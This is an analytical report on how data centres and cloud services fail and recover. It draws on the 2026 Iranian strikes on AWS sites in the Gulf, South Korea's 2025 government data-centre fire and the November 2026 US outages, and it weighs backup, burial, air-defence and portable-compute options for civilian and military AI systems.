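On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and was more than its multi-zone services were designed to withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS has not published how many customers were unable to move.

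AWS gave no date for full recovery in the UAE or Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones and that the next update on Bahrain was due in early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will probably have been offline for about nine months. A customer with a copy of its data in Europe could have been working again within hours or days.

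### Whether Iran chose the sites for their military work

Amazon has confirmed damage, disruption and lost data, but it has not confirmed any military reason for the attacks. The company declined to comment on that point (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Iran's explanations have varied. In March its Fars News Agency wrote that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, which suggests that Iran did not already know what that role was. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the force that claimed responsibility, later accused Amazon more directly of supporting the American military.

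In July the Guards gave two reasons within four days for the attacks they claimed on Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) relays the first, retaliation for an American strike on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. Sputnik's *伊朗伊斯兰革命卫队声称已摧毁亚马逊在巴林数据中心的残余建筑* (2026) relays the second, that the Amazon site had an important role in gathering intelligence for US forces. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its reports are reasonable evidence of what Iran announced but poor evidence that the accusation about intelligence gathering is true.

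Independent evidence supports the claim that the July missiles hit something. CNBC could not verify the claim on the day (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). A week later, CFi.CN's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026) reported that European satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites. It also cited the conflict monitor ACLED, which recorded attacks on one of those sites on 22 and 24 July. On 21 July, when Iran first claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure, ACLED recorded a hit on a Bahraini telecoms company's data centre, which hosts AWS services.

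Iran fairly clearly meant to hit the AWS buildings in the UAE, given the direct hits on two separate buildings and the repeated strikes in July. It is harder to establish what Iran knew about the work inside. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. Kahn cites news reports that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the campaign against Iran.

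None of this shows that that work was done in the Gulf buildings. The classified cloud regions that AWS has announced for American agencies are in the United States, and Kahn reports that nobody outside knows whether the strikes affected military computing. Iran probably attacked Amazon because it serves the American military, or simply because it is a prominent American company. In April the Guards also threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Whatever Iran's motive, a bank with servers in the same building was exposed to the same damage.

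Kahn describes the March attacks in the Gulf as the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. But Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. The Gulf attacks may still be the first on a large commercial cloud company. The outcomes also differed, because Ukraine had changed its law shortly before the invasion to let government data move abroad, and much of it was soon on servers in other countries.

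### A battery fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, an accidental fire broke out at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for much of the national government. Workers were moving backup lithium-ion batteries out of a server room when one caught fire. The fire lasted about 22 hours and destroyed 96 government systems. Staff shut down hundreds more to protect them. The government initially counted 647 systems out of service, and later raised the figure to 709.

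The government had other data centres, but only some of the systems had a duplicate ready to run there. Restoring the systems took about three months. A file store called G-Drive, which about 125,000 civil servants used, had no copy outside the building, and its 858 terabytes of documents were lost.

Officials said G-Drive was too large to back up elsewhere. This is not very convincing, because a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second line could have copied all of it in about eight days, and later copies would have needed only the changes. The more likely obstacles are the cost of a second store and the lack of a firm rule requiring one. Operators of AI sites have less excuse, because a 131-gigabyte model, the size of one in NVIDIA's catalogue, would take under two minutes to copy over the same line.

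### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large American organisations lost services within a week, which led many people to suspect a common attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the stated cause of each:

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and office software failed worldwide | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
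| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service disrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network disrupted | Maintenance |

The NSA described the problem as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency was patching security flaws in PHP, a common programming language, and that some systems did not restart as expected.

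The NSA's network disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). On the first evening, the agency closed its headquarters to most employees. Once the network was working again, managers still staggered arrivals because logging in strained the system more than anything else. Presumably, the network could support a normal day's work before it could handle everyone logging in at once. Agencies should allow for this when they estimate how long a recovery will take.

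The agency's assurance about its missions is compatible with the three days of disruption, since intelligence systems may run separately from the network staff use to communicate. Two unnamed sources told Matishak that work on the Middle East at the agency's Georgia site did not suffer. But all the evidence on this point comes from the agency or people close to it.

Clayton ruled out a cyberattack or a coordinated effort by another state as the cause of the failures, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "completely unrelated". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also saw no sign of an attack, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). They made these statements on the day of the NSA outage, before anyone could have finished a full investigation. But the government and the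 companies had not changed their position a week later, and the different causes they gave make coincidence plausible. A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system, but no public evidence links it to the outages.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, which led to urgent calls for updates. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw the NSA was patching. Warner is right about the broader point that if AI finds flaws in many systems at once, organisations have to patch them all at once, and some patches will go wrong.

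Redundant hardware does not protect a service if every copy receives the same faulty patch. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of preventing servers from restarting. An agency that patches three duplicate servers together has a 2% chance of losing the service. If it patches and tests one server first, a bad patch disables only that server. The other two remain open to attack during the test, so the delay should be short when attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes.

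### Why three backups can fail together

Suppose an agency keeps the same service at three sites, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each site's losses come from events that destroy all three, such as a war. Each site then has a 0.1% chance of a shared loss and a 0.9% chance of a separate one. The chance of losing all three is approximately:

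0.001 + 0.009³ = 0.0010007

That is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the shared events. The result depends heavily on the share of losses that strike all the sites together:

| Share of losses that hit all three sites | Yearly chance of losing all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

Adding a fourth site exposed to the same events would hardly help, because the 0.1% chance of a single event taking out every site would remain. Moving one of the three sites somewhere those events could not affect it would cut the chance of losing everything to about one in 90,000, assuming it still had a 1% risk of its own.

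A yearly average also doesn't show when losses are most likely. If the chance of losing every site at once averages 0.1% a year, only war could cause such a loss, and war has a 2% chance of starting in any year, then the chance of losing every site is 5% in a year with a war, when an agency would need its computers most.

The public cases do not provide the figures for such a calculation. AWS has 39 regions with at least three zones each, or at least 117 zones in total. Four of them, two in the UAE and two in Bahrain, failed in the 2026 war. That is about 3% in one year, but all four failures belong to one conflict, so the figure is almost useless for estimating the risk to a site in Ohio or Singapore. An average over peaceful years would be much lower and just as misleading for Bahrain.

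Operators also choose what to disclose. According to The Stack, AWS first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it reported disruption, and it answered no questions outside its status page. Cloud companies have to tell customers something when services stop, but an armed force that loses a classified computing site has no such duty and a good reason to keep quiet. There may therefore have been strikes on military data centres that never became public.

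### Distance, burial and air defence

Keeping a copy of the data far away is the cheapest remedy and has the best record, since it is how most AWS customers recovered. The main drawback is delay. A signal needs about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which is too slow for a database that has to confirm every change at both sites, so its operator would have to accept losing the last few seconds of data if the main site failed. Delay hardly matters for model weights, because they rarely change. National law can be a bigger obstacle, because many governments require sensitive data to stay inside the country. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometres long, so a state that size can get enough distance only by storing data with an ally.

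A distant backup of a model also needs spare computing capacity nearby to run it. If an agency stores its model in another country but has no accelerators there, its data will survive an outage at its main data centre but its service will be interrupted.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the servers would protect the chips and the data, but their heat still has to reach the surface. Knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A buried water tank could absorb the heat for a useful length of time only at a small site. Warming 100 cubic metres of water by 10°C would absorb the heat of eight 10-kilowatt servers for about 14 hours, but that of a 100-megawatt data centre for only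 about 42 seconds. Burial therefore makes most sense for a small military site, or for the data storage at a large one.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested missile defence for data centres in the Middle East. This could protect the chillers and generators as well as the servers, but it needs to be extremely reliable. If a defence stops 90% of incoming drones and ten arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. If it stops 99%, the chance is still almost 10%. Interceptors can also cost many times as much as the drones they destroy, and a government at war will want them for air bases and cities too.

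The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that the head of a defence technology company advised commercial firms to coordinate with the military for protection. Coordinating is a sensible way to get warnings of an attack. But closer ties might strengthen an enemy's claim that a firm's data centre is a military target, which would put the centre's civilian customers at greater risk.

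Portable computing avoids concentrating hardware in one known building. Eight servers with 64 GPUs in total need roughly 100 kilowatts with cooling, which a trailer-mounted generator can supply for about 650 litres of diesel a day. Several units in different places would be harder to find than a data centre, although their heat and radio signals could reveal their locations. Each would also need fuel, maintenance and guards. They could run a large model for a headquarters but could not replace the data centres that train one.

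The best backup for a unit near the front may be a smaller model that runs on the unit's own equipment. An eight-billion-parameter model with eight bits per weight takes up about eight gigabytes, so it fits on a good laptop, where it can keep working when the network fails. It will be less capable than a model in a data centre, and an enemy could capture it. The unit would have to practise with it beforehand, because staff who are used to a stronger model may trust the weaker one too much.

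### Frontier AI sites abroad

The strikes came as American companies were planning some of their largest AI sites in the Gulf, which offers cheap energy and plenty of investment. One is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. The war may be one reason, but large building projects stall for many other reasons.

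Supporters of sites abroad can cite a shortage of computing capacity. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce it is. If the United States cannot supply enough electricity at home, ruling out sites in friendly countries could slow its AI companies, and those countries might buy Chinese equipment instead.

The case against overseas data centres is that they put valuable equipment within an enemy's reach. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm their rivals may increasingly target data centres. OpenAI's expected share of the campus would hold about 500,000 chips, assuming each uses two kilowatts, including cooling. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $15 billion. Iran might also expect a milder response if it attacked that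 campus than if it attacked a data centre in Virginia.

How much an attack would harm national security depends on the work at the site. A company training a model there could keep its checkpoints in another country and lose only hours of progress, but it would have to find other accelerators to continue. Commercial services could move to other regions, as most of Amazon's customers did. A site in the Gulf is poorly suited to military work that has to continue during a war there, unless the armed forces have reserved enough capacity elsewhere and practised moving to it.
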